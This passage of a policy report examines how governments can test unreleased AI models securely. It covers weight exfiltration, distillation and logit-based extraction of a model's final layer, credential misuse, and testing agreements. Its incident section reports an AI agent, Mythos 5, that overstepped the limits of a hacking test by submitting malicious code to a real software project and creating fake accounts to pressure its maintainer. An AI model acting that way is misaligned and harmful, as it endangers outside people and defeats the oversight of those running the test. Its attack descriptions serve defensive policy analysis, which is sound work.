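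In November 2016 the CFTC offered a compromise in its revised proposal, *Regulation Automated Trading* (2016). To get code, its staff would need either a subpoena or a "special call", a formal demand by the agency itself, and the commissioners would have to vote to approve either one, according to the law firm Cadwalader (2016). The commissioners voted two to one to publish the proposal for comment. Christopher Giancarlo voted against it, mainly because the agency could still get code without a subpoena, according to the industry association FIA (2016). In *Statement of Dissent by Commissioner J. Christopher Giancarlo*, Giancarlo (2016) called the repository requirement "now notorious" and argued that it undid any public good the rule might achieve.

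FIA was also dissatisfied. Its president, Walt Lukken, argued that source code deserved the same legal protection as other intellectual property, according to Markets Media's *CFTC Source Code Proposal Raises Grave Concerns*. Firms can challenge a subpoena they consider excessive in federal court, but they believed that with a special call, the agency seeking the code would also decide whether it should have it. The 2016 revision did not resolve this complaint, because it only moved the decision from the CFTC's staff to its commissioners.

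Giancarlo became the CFTC's chairman in 2017. In 2020, the agency withdrew the whole proposal and adopted broader principles that made exchanges responsible for preventing electronic trading from causing disruptions.

No firm ever handed over code under the proposal, so we don't know whether the CFTC would have kept it safe. The episode does show that owners care about how a regulator can demand a product, as well as how it is stored. The firms had tolerated subpoenas and were not asking for their code to be exempt from all demands. An AI developer that voluntarily gives AISI a log-in can refuse the next request, so it has less need for a judge's protection. A developer facing a compulsory evaluation by the EU AI Office is much closer to the trading firms' position.

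### Inspecting a warhead

Suppose a country promises to dismantle a nuclear bomb and invites inspectors from a country without nuclear weapons. The inspectors want to be sure that the bomb is real and that nobody secretly removes the plutonium. But under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, they must not learn anything that would help their own country build a bomb.

Norway and the United Kingdom began working on this problem in 2007, using managed access and information barriers. Managed access lets outsiders into a sensitive site under agreed rules, while the host covers or closes off whatever they must not see. An information barrier is a device that measures a secret object and shows only whether it passes an agreed test.

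The two countries tried both during a pair of exercises in Norway and described the exercises to the treaty's members (Norway and the United Kingdom, 2010). They swapped roles to avoid exposing real secrets. Norway played "Torland", a nuclear power dismantling its "Odin" bombs, and the British played inspectors from "Luvania". The mock bomb contained a radioactive cobalt-60 source instead of plutonium.

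In December 2008 the inspectors visited the mock weapons laboratory to learn its layout and agree broadly on what they could do. They returned in June 2009 and spent several days following one bomb through dismantlement. Torland had asked for a short CV from each inspector and checked their identities whenever they entered the high-security area. They handed over phones and watches, notionally changed into clothes that Torland provided, and went through a metal-detector search. Inside, guards escorted them past shrouded equipment and areas marked as off limits. They took notes on numbered pads, which Torland collected and read before they left.

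Before dismantlement began, the inspectors swept the rooms with radiation monitors to check for other, hidden radioactive material. They then sealed places where someone might take material out. The seals came from Torland, so the inspectors added glitter in glue, which set in a random pattern that was hard to reproduce. They photographed each seal and later compared the pictures at a station outside the secure area, where they could use their own software.

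At each stage of dismantlement, Torland presented a closed container that supposedly held the radioactive part of the bomb. Torland's staff operated the information barrier while the inspectors watched. A germanium detector recorded the energies of the gamma rays from the container, and an electronic unit compared them with the pattern of the declared material. The unit showed a green light if the material was present and a red light if it was absent or there was too little of it. It then deleted the measurements. The other containers were supposed to hold no radioactive material, so the inspectors checked them with ordinary radiation monitors, which would reveal nothing secret.

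The barrier gave a green light all four times. The inspectors said they were highly confident that they had followed the declared object from start to finish, and Torland was satisfied that it had kept its secrets.

#### What the exercises left open

The inspectors could not confirm that the object was an Odin bomb. They had looked at its casing, taken some measurements and read redacted documents about its history, but a lump of the right material in a box would have produced the same green light. Norway and the United Kingdom call this the initialisation problem. A country could let inspectors follow a dummy through the whole process while keeping the real bomb elsewhere. Similarly, an AI developer could give an institute a weaker model than the one it uses, so proving which model was tested matters as much as protecting it.

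A shroud placed over tools for security might also have concealed a container for removing material, and the inspectors could not seal the shrouded tools because the host needed them for the work. Some seals peeled off the painted walls. At times the inspectors outnumbered the host's staff, so some inspectors had the chance to take measurements unsupervised. The host also realised that an inspector might work out a secret by combining several answers that were each harmless alone.

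A third exercise, at Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment in December 2010, put more weight on security, with Britain as host and Norway as inspector. Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) reports that the host did not provide building plans or discuss how the bomb's container was made, and that it used ambiguous terms for parts of the site. The inspectors could not tell whether there were routes for removing material, whether their seals would work on the container, or whether the host could fool a radiation measurement. Managed access can limit what inspectors learn so much that the visit is not worth making.

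#### Trusting the measuring device

The information barrier was more successful as engineering. In 2012 the two countries tested a new version on real plutonium at Dounreay in Scotland. It measured the proportions of the isotopes plutonium-239 and plutonium-240 and indicated whether the plutonium was weapons-grade without revealing its exact composition.

The threshold must be fixed beforehand. If inspectors could choose a new one for every measurement, they could start in the middle of the possible range and halve the range with each answer from the device's light. Ten answers would reveal the secret to within about a thousandth of the original range.

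The harder problem is that both sides have to trust the box. The host fears that the inspectors have hidden something inside that stores or transmits the full measurement, while the inspectors fear that the host has rigged it to show green whatever is in the container. The host may lose its secret if the inspectors take the box home to examine it after use, but if the host keeps it, the inspectors cannot be sure what it did.

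Norway and the United Kingdom tried to ease this by designing the device together from simple parts that either side could buy. Before a measurement, the inspectors could ask the host to replace any module and take the original away to check. The host would not know which module they would pick, so it would risk exposure if it tampered with one. After a measurement, the inspectors could examine every module except the one that had processed the data, which is the one a cheating host would probably want to alter.

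The team also wrote the software twice, once in a high-level language and once in assembly code, which is much closer to what the processor runs, to find out which version would be easier to authenticate. The engineers in Banbury faced a larger version of this problem when they had to show that the code they had read was the code in the machine. In the 2009 exercise the teams had only pretended to authenticate the equipment, and in 2015 the two governments still described the barrier as a research tool that would be hard to use in practice.

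Getting each party to trust the measurement system remains a major challenge, according to *Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware* (Brotz, Polack and colleagues, 2024). The paper describes a design from Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, in which the host supplies the hardware that handles the secret measurements and the inspectors supply the program that runs on it. Each side also has its own unit for reading the non-secret result. The host can then be confident that the hardware contains no hidden transmitter. The inspectors know what the program is supposed to calculate, but they still need assurance that the host's hardware runs it as written.

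Good equipment would not remove the human difficulties. A separate American and British exercise in 2010 and 2011 showed how easily the participants' confidence in the process could be disrupted, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement*.

An information barrier also works better for questions about a model that are agreed in advance than for those that come up during testing. Two governments could agree on a set of hacking tasks and let a device reveal only whether a model solved more than half. But they could not investigate a strange answer, because the barrier would hide it.

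### How does an unreleased model compare?

Trading code resembles a model most closely because it is a secret file that anyone can copy and a competitor could quickly profit from. But a thief would need market connections and capital to use it, and a strategy tends to lose its value as markets change or rivals adopt it. Someone who steals a model's weights needs powerful computers, but can then use the model for anything it can do, including uses the developer's safeguards would have blocked.

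Huawei's arrangement is the most useful working example, since people outside the company's normal chain of command examined easily copied files for years. But Huawei could keep the files on its own premises, and the examiners were mostly looking for faults in the code. An institute testing a model, by contrast, has to use the abilities that the developer may be withholding. The table lists a log-in and a copy of the weights separately.

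| Product | How easily could someone copy it? | What could a thief do with it? | Can the owner withdraw access? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine sample | With difficulty, because the vial does not contain the manufacturing process | Use or sell a few doses | Rarely necessary, since testing uses up the vials |
| Huawei's source code | Easily, if a file left the secure building | Look for flaws to attack networks, or help a rival manufacturer | Yes, by closing the centre or withholding new code, though examiners remember what they read |
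| Trading firm's source code | Easily | Imitate the strategy or trade against it | Not from a regulator that has lawfully obtained a copy |
| Warhead under inspection | With great difficulty, because a builder also needs plutonium or enriched uranium | Use design secrets to advance a weapons programme | Yes, by ending the visit, though inspectors keep what they learned |
| Unreleased model, through a log-in | The weights stay with the developer | Use the model's abilities until the developer notices | Yes, within moments, though the user keeps the answers |
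| Unreleased model, as a copy of the weights | Easily, like any other file | Run the model without limits or supervision | No |

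## What can leak from access to a model that cannot leak from a report?

Access to an unreleased model can expose its weights and abilities, as well as some design details that a report might contain. These leak in different ways, so protecting one may not protect another.

### Copying the weights

The most complete leak is a copy of the model's weights. In February 2023, Meta gave approved outside researchers access to LLaMA, a language model it was still developing. Hurel and colleagues recount that the full model, including its weights, ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Meta could not delete the copies that strangers had downloaded.

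Query access does not include the model's file, but an intruder who broke into the developer's servers might try to smuggle it out by disguising pieces of it as ordinary answers. A calculation with invented figures shows how slow this would be. Suppose the model has a trillion parameters, or weights, each stored in one byte, and the developer lets the institute receive 50 million output tokens. A token is a chunk of text, often a short word or part of a longer one, and is about four bytes long.

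- Weights: 1,000,000,000,000 × 1 byte = 1 terabyte
- Outputs: 50,000,000 × 4 bytes = 200 megabytes
- Outputs as a share of the weights: 0.02%

The intruder would need 5,000 such allowances to copy the whole file. Compressing the weights would reduce that number, but by far less than a factor of 5,000. A cap on outputs can therefore stop the intruder from extracting the weights through the log-in.

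But the cap has to count all the data that leaves, not only the text. Suppose the institute has grey-box access and receives, with each output token, the model's score for every token in its vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and two bytes per score, that is 200 kilobytes per output token. Over 50 million tokens, the scores would total 10 terabytes, ten times the size of the model. An intruder would have plenty of room to hide a copy of the weights among them.

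A cap also does not stop an employee from copying the file onto a disk. Hurel and colleagues note that security researchers have documented dozens of ways to attack model weights, and evaluators who work directly on the weights need different protections.

### Learning from the answers

Distillation means training another model on a model's outputs so that it gains some of the same abilities. Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), but they object when a rival distils them without permission.

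An output cap is much weaker against distillation because the rival uses the answers as worked examples to adjust the weights of its own model, rather than to recover the original's trillion weights. The rival's model can already write and reason. Two hundred megabytes is a tiny fraction of the size of the original's weights, but it holds as much text as several hundred long books.

*Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues, 2026) describes a distillation experiment in which another team put 10,000 questions to GPT-5.4 mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, and used the results to train an open model with 7 billion parameters. Trained on the answers alone, the open model solved 68.4 percent of the problems in a mathematics test. It solved 76.0 percent when the team also reconstructed the reasoning that had probably led to each answer and trained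 on that.

A data set of 10,000 answers averaging 5,000 tokens each would fit within the illustrative allowance of 50 million tokens. However, the experiment involved a small model and one subject. It shows that a modest number of answers can noticeably improve a particular skill, but not that anyone could reproduce a leading model's whole range of abilities this way.

Most of the campaigns that developers have reported were much bigger. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of holding more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of them, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000, according to AI Productivity's *Anthropic Caught DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, and MiniMax Distilling Claude at Scale*. Even DeepSeek's share would fit into 50 million tokens only if the answers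 averaged no more than about 333 tokens, or a few paragraphs.

*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), from the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, names six Chinese developers and describes the extraction of "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges" from several American companies' models since at least late 2024. One billion tokens is 20 times the allowance in the example, so capping access at that allowance would prevent a campaign on this scale. But the developers may have taken more than they needed.

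Research on smaller models suggests that the necessary amount could be lower or higher. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that distillation works more easily when further training follows it. In reinforcement learning, a model practises on problems and a program rewards it for correct answers. A rival could therefore start its model on the stolen answers and then rely on practice. However, reinforcement learning alone worked better than distillation in the paper's comparisons. The small models also learned slightly more from a teacher of their own size than from a larger one, which suggests that a weak developer may be unable to learn much from a very advanced model.

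The variety of the questions matters as well as their number. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) describes an attacker by two budgets, the total number of queries and the number of distinct prompts. An institute that runs the same few hacking challenges hundreds of times makes many queries but uses few distinct prompts. Its logs are probably less useful for distillation than the same volume of text from someone who chose the questions for that purpose.

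#### The hidden reasoning

Many models work through a problem in writing before they answer. This reasoning is especially useful for distillation because it shows each step, and the main developers now hide it from ordinary customers or show only a summary. Evaluators often want to read it, for example to see whether the model detected that it was being tested, so an institute may ask for the output that a rival would most want.

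Hiding the reasoning has not always worked. Panfilov and colleagues recovered it from services run by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in July 2026. They told the companies before publishing, and afterwards could no longer repeat the attack. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes a real campaign with the same aim, which also began in early July. The operators obtained the reasoning by manipulating their interactions with the model, without breaking the company's encryption or getting into a database.

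Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that new defences have cut the amount of data harvested by around 90 to 99 percent. Some defences that researchers have proposed would be awkward for an institute, though, because they rewrite the reasoning or deliberately distort the outputs. The institute would then be testing something other than the model it had asked for. Other protections for queries may suit testing better.

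Distillation from the transcripts in a report is possible in principle. But even a 200-page report made up entirely of transcripts, at 500 words per page, holds only about 130,000 tokens, roughly 0.3 percent of the allowance in the example.

### Working out how the model is built

Sufficiently detailed outputs can reveal part of a model's design. The best-known demonstration relied on a feature that looked harmless, and the companies involved have since changed their services.

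To choose the next token, a language model gives a score to every token in its vocabulary. Just before this step, the model has represented the text so far as a list of *h* numbers, where *h* is called its width. The last layer of the model is a matrix **W**, which turns the list into scores:

scores = **W** × (list of *h* numbers)

The vocabulary is much larger than the width. The original LLaMA models, for example, had a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and widths between 4,096 and 8,192. All 32,000 scores therefore come from at most 8,192 numbers and cannot vary independently. If someone collects the full scores for many different prompts, each new set will eventually be a combination of earlier ones, and the number of sets collected by then equals the width.

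Carlini, Paleka and colleagues first confirmed this on open models in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). On one with a width (*h*) of 2,048, new queries stopped adding information after 2,048 sets of scores. The same data let the researchers calculate the last layer, apart from an *h* × *h* matrix that they could not determine.

Commercial services showed customers the scores of only a few tokens at a time, but also let them adjust the scores of tokens they chose. Researchers used these features together to reconstruct the remaining scores. With OpenAI's permission, they recovered the whole last layer of two older models, ada and babbage, for under $20. They also found the width of gpt-3.5-turbo, which OpenAI confirmed, and estimated that recovering its last layer would cost under $2,000 in queries. They did not extract that layer, to protect the model's security.

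OpenAI and Google then changed their services to prevent the attack or make it more expensive. Carlini and colleagues suggested several defences, such as not letting customers use both features in the same query, which would make the attack about ten times more expensive. They saw no obvious way to extend the attack beyond the last layer. If the trillion-parameter model in the earlier example had a width of 10,000 and a vocabulary of 100,000, the last layer would contain a billion numbers, or 0.1 percent of the model. Those numbers would help a competitor learn about the design, but they would not let anyone run the model.

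An institute that requests grey-box access asks for the kind of detail that made this possible. The developer can still provide that detail, perhaps with fewer scores or added noise, but noise also makes the scores less useful for testing.

Reports can leak some of the same information. Carlini and colleagues mention earlier attempts to estimate the undisclosed sizes of models by comparing their published test results with those of models of known size. So a report containing only scores on standard tests may let readers guess the model's size. The queries to gpt-3.5-turbo, by contrast, gave its exact width.

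### Using someone else's log-in

In April 2026 Anthropic announced a limited release of Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities. Anthropic gave access to a small group of companies, including Apple and Goldman Sachs, according to eWeek's *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI*. On the day of the announcement, a few members of a private online forum began using the model without permission.

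Bloomberg broke the story about the group later that month. The group reportedly got in with the credentials of a member who worked for a contractor that did evaluation work for Anthropic (SiliconANGLE, 2026). To find the model, they guessed its web address, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*. Fortune (2026) reported that the guess relied on information about Anthropic's past practices, which hackers had earlier obtained from Mercor, an AI training startup. Leaked information therefore helped the group gain access to the product.

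The group used the model regularly, though reportedly not for cyberattacks, and still had access when Bloomberg published its story. Anthropic told reporters that it was investigating "a report claiming unauthorized access" through a contractor's systems. It had no indication that the activity had spread beyond those systems or affected its own. Anthropic does not appear to have published any findings since, so it is unclear what the group asked the model or exactly when its access ended.

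As far as anyone has reported, the weights never left Anthropic's control, and nobody needed them to use the model. A developer can cut off a log-in within moments, but only after it notices that the wrong person is using it. Anthropic's wording suggests that it may have learned of the group from someone outside the company.

This group seems to have done little harm, but people can do a lot with query access alone. Hurel and colleagues cite a 2025 case in which a criminal used Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, to search for targets, collect passwords and break into networks. The attacks may have affected 17 or more organisations, including some in healthcare and the emergency services.

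An institute's records of its sessions with a model can also expose log-in details. Panfilov and colleagues examined 6,708 records of sessions with AI models that people had posted online. The records included encrypted reasoning, which the people posting them could not read. When the researchers decoded it, they found 182 credentials, such as passwords and the digital keys that programs use to log in. Some people had removed sensitive details from the visible text without knowing that the encrypted part repeated them.

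An institute that sends a complete session log to a foreign colleague could make the same mistake, because it cannot read the encrypted parts to check them. Deleting those parts before sending the log would solve the problem.

### How one group of experts rated the risks

Hurel and colleagues tried to organize such risks into a common scheme for outside evaluations. They held three online workshops between October and December 2025, consulted individual experts, and had drafts reviewed in early 2026. In all, 39 experts contributed, including evaluators, security specialists and staff from AI developers.

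The scheme has seven categories of risk. Model theft covers both copying the weights and distillation. Capability reconstruction means learning enough about how a developer trained a model to build a similar one. Model manipulation means changing the model, for example by adding a hidden weakness. Jailbreaking means getting around the model's safeguards without changing the model. The other three are accidental exposure, stolen credentials, and access that stays open after it should have ended. Hurel and colleagues treat weaponisation, or using the model to cause harm, as a possible result of these risks rather than a separate category.

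They then rated how much each kind of access contributes to each risk. "High" means an attack would be significantly harder without that access. "Medium" means the access clearly helps an attacker, and "low" means it helps only indirectly or a little. The full matrix also covers access to training data, settings, connected tools and computing equipment.

| Risk | Sending queries | Reading the model's internals | Changing the model's internals | Seeing evaluation data and results |
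|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Medium | High | Medium | Not applicable |
| Capability reconstruction | Low | Medium | Not applicable | Medium |
| Model manipulation | Not applicable | Not applicable | High | Low |
| Jailbreak | High | Medium | High | Medium |
| Weaponisation | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| Accidental exposure | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Stolen credentials | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |
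| Access left open | Medium | Not applicable | High | Not applicable |

Hurel and colleagues place queries among the kinds of access with the lowest overall risk, but rate them medium for model theft, because of distillation, and high for jailbreaks. The last column, evaluation results, is the closest to a report and has no rating for theft, which fits the view that a report cannot leak the model itself. But evaluation results score higher than queries for capability reconstruction, because they show which abilities a developer has achieved and where its work is heading. Access to training data scores higher still. A developer that mainly wants to hide how it built a model may therefore prefer to give an institute a log-in rather than a detailed document.

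The ratings describe how much the access helps an attacker, not how bad the result would be. For example, stolen credentials get "medium" in all four columns, although credentials that let a thief change a model could do far more damage than credentials for a folder of test results.

Hurel and colleagues call the ratings indicative and expect people to revise them for particular cases. They acknowledge that some of the threats are hypothetical and that many of their examples do not come from external evaluations. Their example of access left open is particularly weak because it concerns a contractor that left a folder of training guidance unprotected.

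Their study covers evaluation companies and independent researchers but excludes access by government regulators and law enforcement, so it would be risky to apply its ratings directly to a government AI institute. Foreign spies may be more interested in an institute than in a small evaluation company, though the institute may also have better security. A government might also want to use a model's hacking abilities itself, and a developer is less likely to worry about this with an academic.

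The study also focuses on what people do with their access, deliberately or by mistake. It mentions that a model may itself behave in ways its developer did not intend, but mostly sets this aside.

### When the model acts

A language model on its own only produces text. To test its hacking abilities, an institute connects it to software that runs the commands the model writes and sends back the results. This combination is called an agent, and if the computer it runs on is connected to the internet, the agent can affect people who have nothing to do with the test.

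This happened at AISI in July 2026. The institute gave several models, including Anthropic's Mythos 5, a challenge in which an agent had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left the internet connection on, as was normal for its hacking tests at the time, and had switched off the developers' cyber safeguards to see what the models could do.

On 28 July AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems, and it contained the incident within about an hour of discovery, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Investigators reviewed all 122 runs of the challenge and found that an agent had acted against real people and organisations in ten of them. Mythos 5 was responsible for nine of the ten, in 43 attempts at the challenge, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).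 Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reported that the investigators counted 19 separate actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. This was an attempted supply-chain attack, in which an attacker tampers with software that other people will later install. The maintainer did not accept the code, and AISI (2026) concluded that nobody had come to harm but still called it a serious incident.

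Part of the explanation seems to be that the model treated real people as part of the test. AISI researchers later recreated the situation in a simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that Mythos 5 often used invalid reasoning to conclude that its targets were simulated. But it also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other developers. An institute therefore cannot make a test safe just by checking that the model understands the limits.

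AISI acknowledged that its test design choices had partly enabled the behaviour. It no longer leaves internet access on by default, and has since worked on isolating and monitoring its tests. One could argue that the incident was one laboratory's mistake, which better isolation would prevent.

Other evaluators have made related mistakes, however. Anthropic described four incidents during hacking tests built by one of its evaluation partners. The partner told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. Anthropic then used Claude to search 9.2 million transcripts with possible signs of internet access for similar cases, and found none as serious. Such incidents therefore seem rare, but they have happened in tests by more than one organisation and for different reasons.

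A developer already runs the same risk when it tests the model itself, but sharing access adds another organisation that has to set up its computers correctly. Keeping the weights on the developer's servers would not help, because the agent's commands run on the institute's machines. A cap on outputs would not help much either, since some malicious code and a few messages from fake accounts use very few tokens. A foreign institute could study how Mythos 5 attacked the software project by reading AISI's records of the July test, without running another agent that might do the same.

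## Which governments have tested unreleased models, and on what terms?

The United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union have all tested AI models before they were generally available. The developers that agreed to supply them are American companies, except for Google DeepMind, a London-based laboratory owned by one. Institutes in other countries have agreements to exchange research and methods, but there is little sign that they have received unreleased models.

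### The first joint tests

Britain was the first government to test unreleased models. AISI reported in February 2024 that it had begun testing advanced systems before deployment. In April it signed an agreement with the American AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, to test models jointly, exchange staff and "share model access".

The U.S. AI Safety Institute signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. Each set up a framework for the institute to receive major new models before and after their public release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The institute also planned to give the companies feedback on safety, working closely with its British partners. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the memoranda did not provide for public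 disclosure of the tests, and some leading developers had no such agreement.

The first model the two institutes tested together was an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They had access for a "limited period" before its release on 22 October 2024, according to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*. They examined its knowledge of biology, its ability to hack and to develop software and AI, and the strength of its safeguards. Each institute ran its own tests, and Anthropic received the findings before it released the model. The institutes then tested OpenAI's o1 on similar terms before its release on 5 December, but did not test its safeguards, according to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*.

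To test hacking ability, the American testers used 40 published challenges, while the British testers used 47, of which 32 were not public. The British percentages in the table cover only "apprentice"-level challenges.

| Model | American tests: new model | American tests: best comparison model | British tests: new model | British tests: best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.5% | 35% | 36% | 29% |
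| o1 | 45% | 35% | 36% | 46% |

Sonnet did slightly worse than the best comparison model on the American institute's tests and better on the British institute's, while o1 did the reverse. These results do not contradict each other, because the institutes used different challenges and some of the gaps are tiny. Sonnet fell short on the American tests by one challenge out of 40. But a government might have thought o1 the best at hacking of the group if it had read only the American report, or unremarkable if it had read only the British one.

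The published summaries also omit AISI's biology findings from both tests, which AISI chose not to publish, so the public documents contain only the American findings on biology.

The version of o1 that the institutes received had trouble using tools and formatting its outputs. They adapted their software to help it recover from errors, but NIST warned that a version better suited to tools might do better on many of the tests. Testing early gives the developer time to act on the findings, but the model may change afterwards.

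NIST called both sets of findings preliminary because the institutes had limited time and resources. AISI has since found that letting an agent use more computing power changes its measured abilities.

### What testers received later

Government testers later received more than early access to models. In September 2025 Anthropic said it had given government researchers systems at several stages of development, non-public configurations, and internal security information, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. The researchers also had early safeguards and classifier data while they tried to get around the protections, and Anthropic changed its defences in response to their findings. In November 2025 AISI published lessons from testing several Claude models for unintended behaviour, including a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5.

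CAISI's May 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI allow testing in classified environments. NIST says developers frequently give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards so it can measure dangerous abilities properly. Evaluators from across the US government can take part, and a group of national security specialists from several agencies gives regular feedback. CAISI had also renegotiated its older agreements to reflect directives from the commerce secretary and the administration's AI Action Plan.

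When the American institute announced its 2024 agreements, it promised to work closely with the British. The 2026 announcement omits this promise and lists a clear understanding of "international AI competition" among the aims.

Britain's AISI made its own arrangements with the same companies. It announced a partnership with Microsoft to evaluate high-risk abilities and test safeguards on the same day that CAISI announced its agreement with Microsoft. It had announced a new research memorandum with Google DeepMind the previous December.

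The international network's joint exercise of July 2025 was about how to test agents for problems such as fraud, hacking and leaks of sensitive information. There is no sign that any developer supplied an unreleased model for it.

### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order creating a voluntary way for developers to show the US government their most capable models early. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), states that nothing in the relevant section authorises a mandatory licence or permit for releasing a model.

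The scheme applies to "covered frontier models", which the order leaves officials to define. They had to develop a classified process for measuring a model's advanced hacking abilities and set the threshold at which a model counts as covered. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which is also an intelligence service, decides which models qualify after consulting other officials. A developer can ask whether a model it is still building qualifies. The government may share its assessments with developers when it considers this appropriate, but a foreign institute might never learn why one model qualified and another did not.

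A developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". For example, if the developer plans to let a group of power companies use the model from 1 October, the government could have it from 1 September. The public might get the model much later, or never. The order sets no minimum, so a developer that offered three days would still be within its terms.

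The order makes this access subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. Rules on insider risk could deal with an official who copies a file, and rules on use could stop an agency from hacking with a model it was given to test. But the order only names these subjects, without specifying where the model runs, who may have a log-in or how long agencies may keep the outputs. It has nothing like the FDA's one-day deadline for reporting a suspected leak. It also creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government in court, so a developer that wants binding protection needs a separate agreement.

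The order does not mention foreign institutes. They might count as trusted partners, but those partners get early access to promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure, which fits a power company better than a testing institute. The framework also lets developers work with the US government to choose the partners, so an American official could influence which foreigners get a model early, even without the power to forbid its release.

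The agencies had until 1 August to design the framework. They finalised it in August but did not publish it, so outsiders do not know what terms it sets on the listed subjects.

The Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, said in July that developers might decline to take part, that the definition of a covered model might be too narrow, and that the review might be too short to find the risks. It also warned that attackers might target federal systems because of the sensitive model details collected there. Companies that take part may face more probing questions about a model's architecture, its training data and their own test results, so giving the government access to the model could lead it to ask for more documents.

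### ENISA's wait for Mythos

Anthropic offered the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, access to Mythos around the beginning of June 2026, but the two sides still had to agree on secure arrangements for using it when a US export directive interrupted them on 12 June. The directive forced Anthropic to suspend foreign users' access to Mythos 5 and to Fable 5, the version for the general public, according to BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026). ENISA was cut off, but some early testers, including the security company Dragos and the network equipment maker Cisco, kept access to the preview version, according to Constantin's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (2026).

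ENISA still had no effective access on 1 July. The US government later lifted the restrictions, and on 10 September the European Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5. This was three months after Anthropic promised access, according to Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI* (2026).

Anthropic had already launched a newer version, Mythos 5.1, on 1 September, with improvements in cybersecurity and biology, but ENISA did not have it, BDM reported. ENISA could therefore study what someone with Mythos 5 might do to a European network, but not how much more they could do with Mythos 5.1. It did have OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to compare with Mythos 5, according to The New Indian Express.

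Neither side appears to have published the terms of ENISA's access. It is unclear whether the model's ordinary safeguards are on when ENISA uses it, or how long ENISA may keep its access.

### The dispute over AISI

Mythos 5.1 also caused trouble between London and Washington, because Anthropic did not give AISI the model before launch. AISI had never before missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model, according to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026). Anthropic's announcement described the model as "only available to a set of U.S. organizations". The company added that it was working with the US government to extend access to partners at home and abroad as quickly as possible, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026).

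On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Kelly (2026) connected the request with the models launched that week. According to Stan, a British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg on 25 September.

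The companies had already launched these models, so AISI could presumably use the public versions like any other customer. But it would lose the chance to test models before launch, when, as eWeek noted, a developer can still change the safeguards. It might also lose access to the special versions without safeguards.

AISI continued its work after the request. On 28 September it published tests of GPT-6 Astra, which had carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. In July, the American and British institutes had published a joint assessment of the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot.

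It is hard to tell how much choice the companies had. Politico described a request, but Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, wrote that the White House had ordered companies to stop sharing their latest models, which prompted Anthropic to restrict Mythos 5.1. The model came out more than three weeks before anyone reported a request, so the government may have made its wishes known earlier, or Anthropic may have acted before it had to. Anthropic declined to comment to Politico. After the June directive, both companies had reason to take even a request seriously.

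On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its position. American developers could again give AISI early access without coming into conflict with the administration, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times. Butcher credited the reversal to private lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, and wrote that AISI had regained access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Both accounts rely on the Telegraph's report. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters.

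The reversal removed an obstacle, but AISI still depends on each developer to offer a model. Neither account gives a date when AISI received Mythos 5.1.

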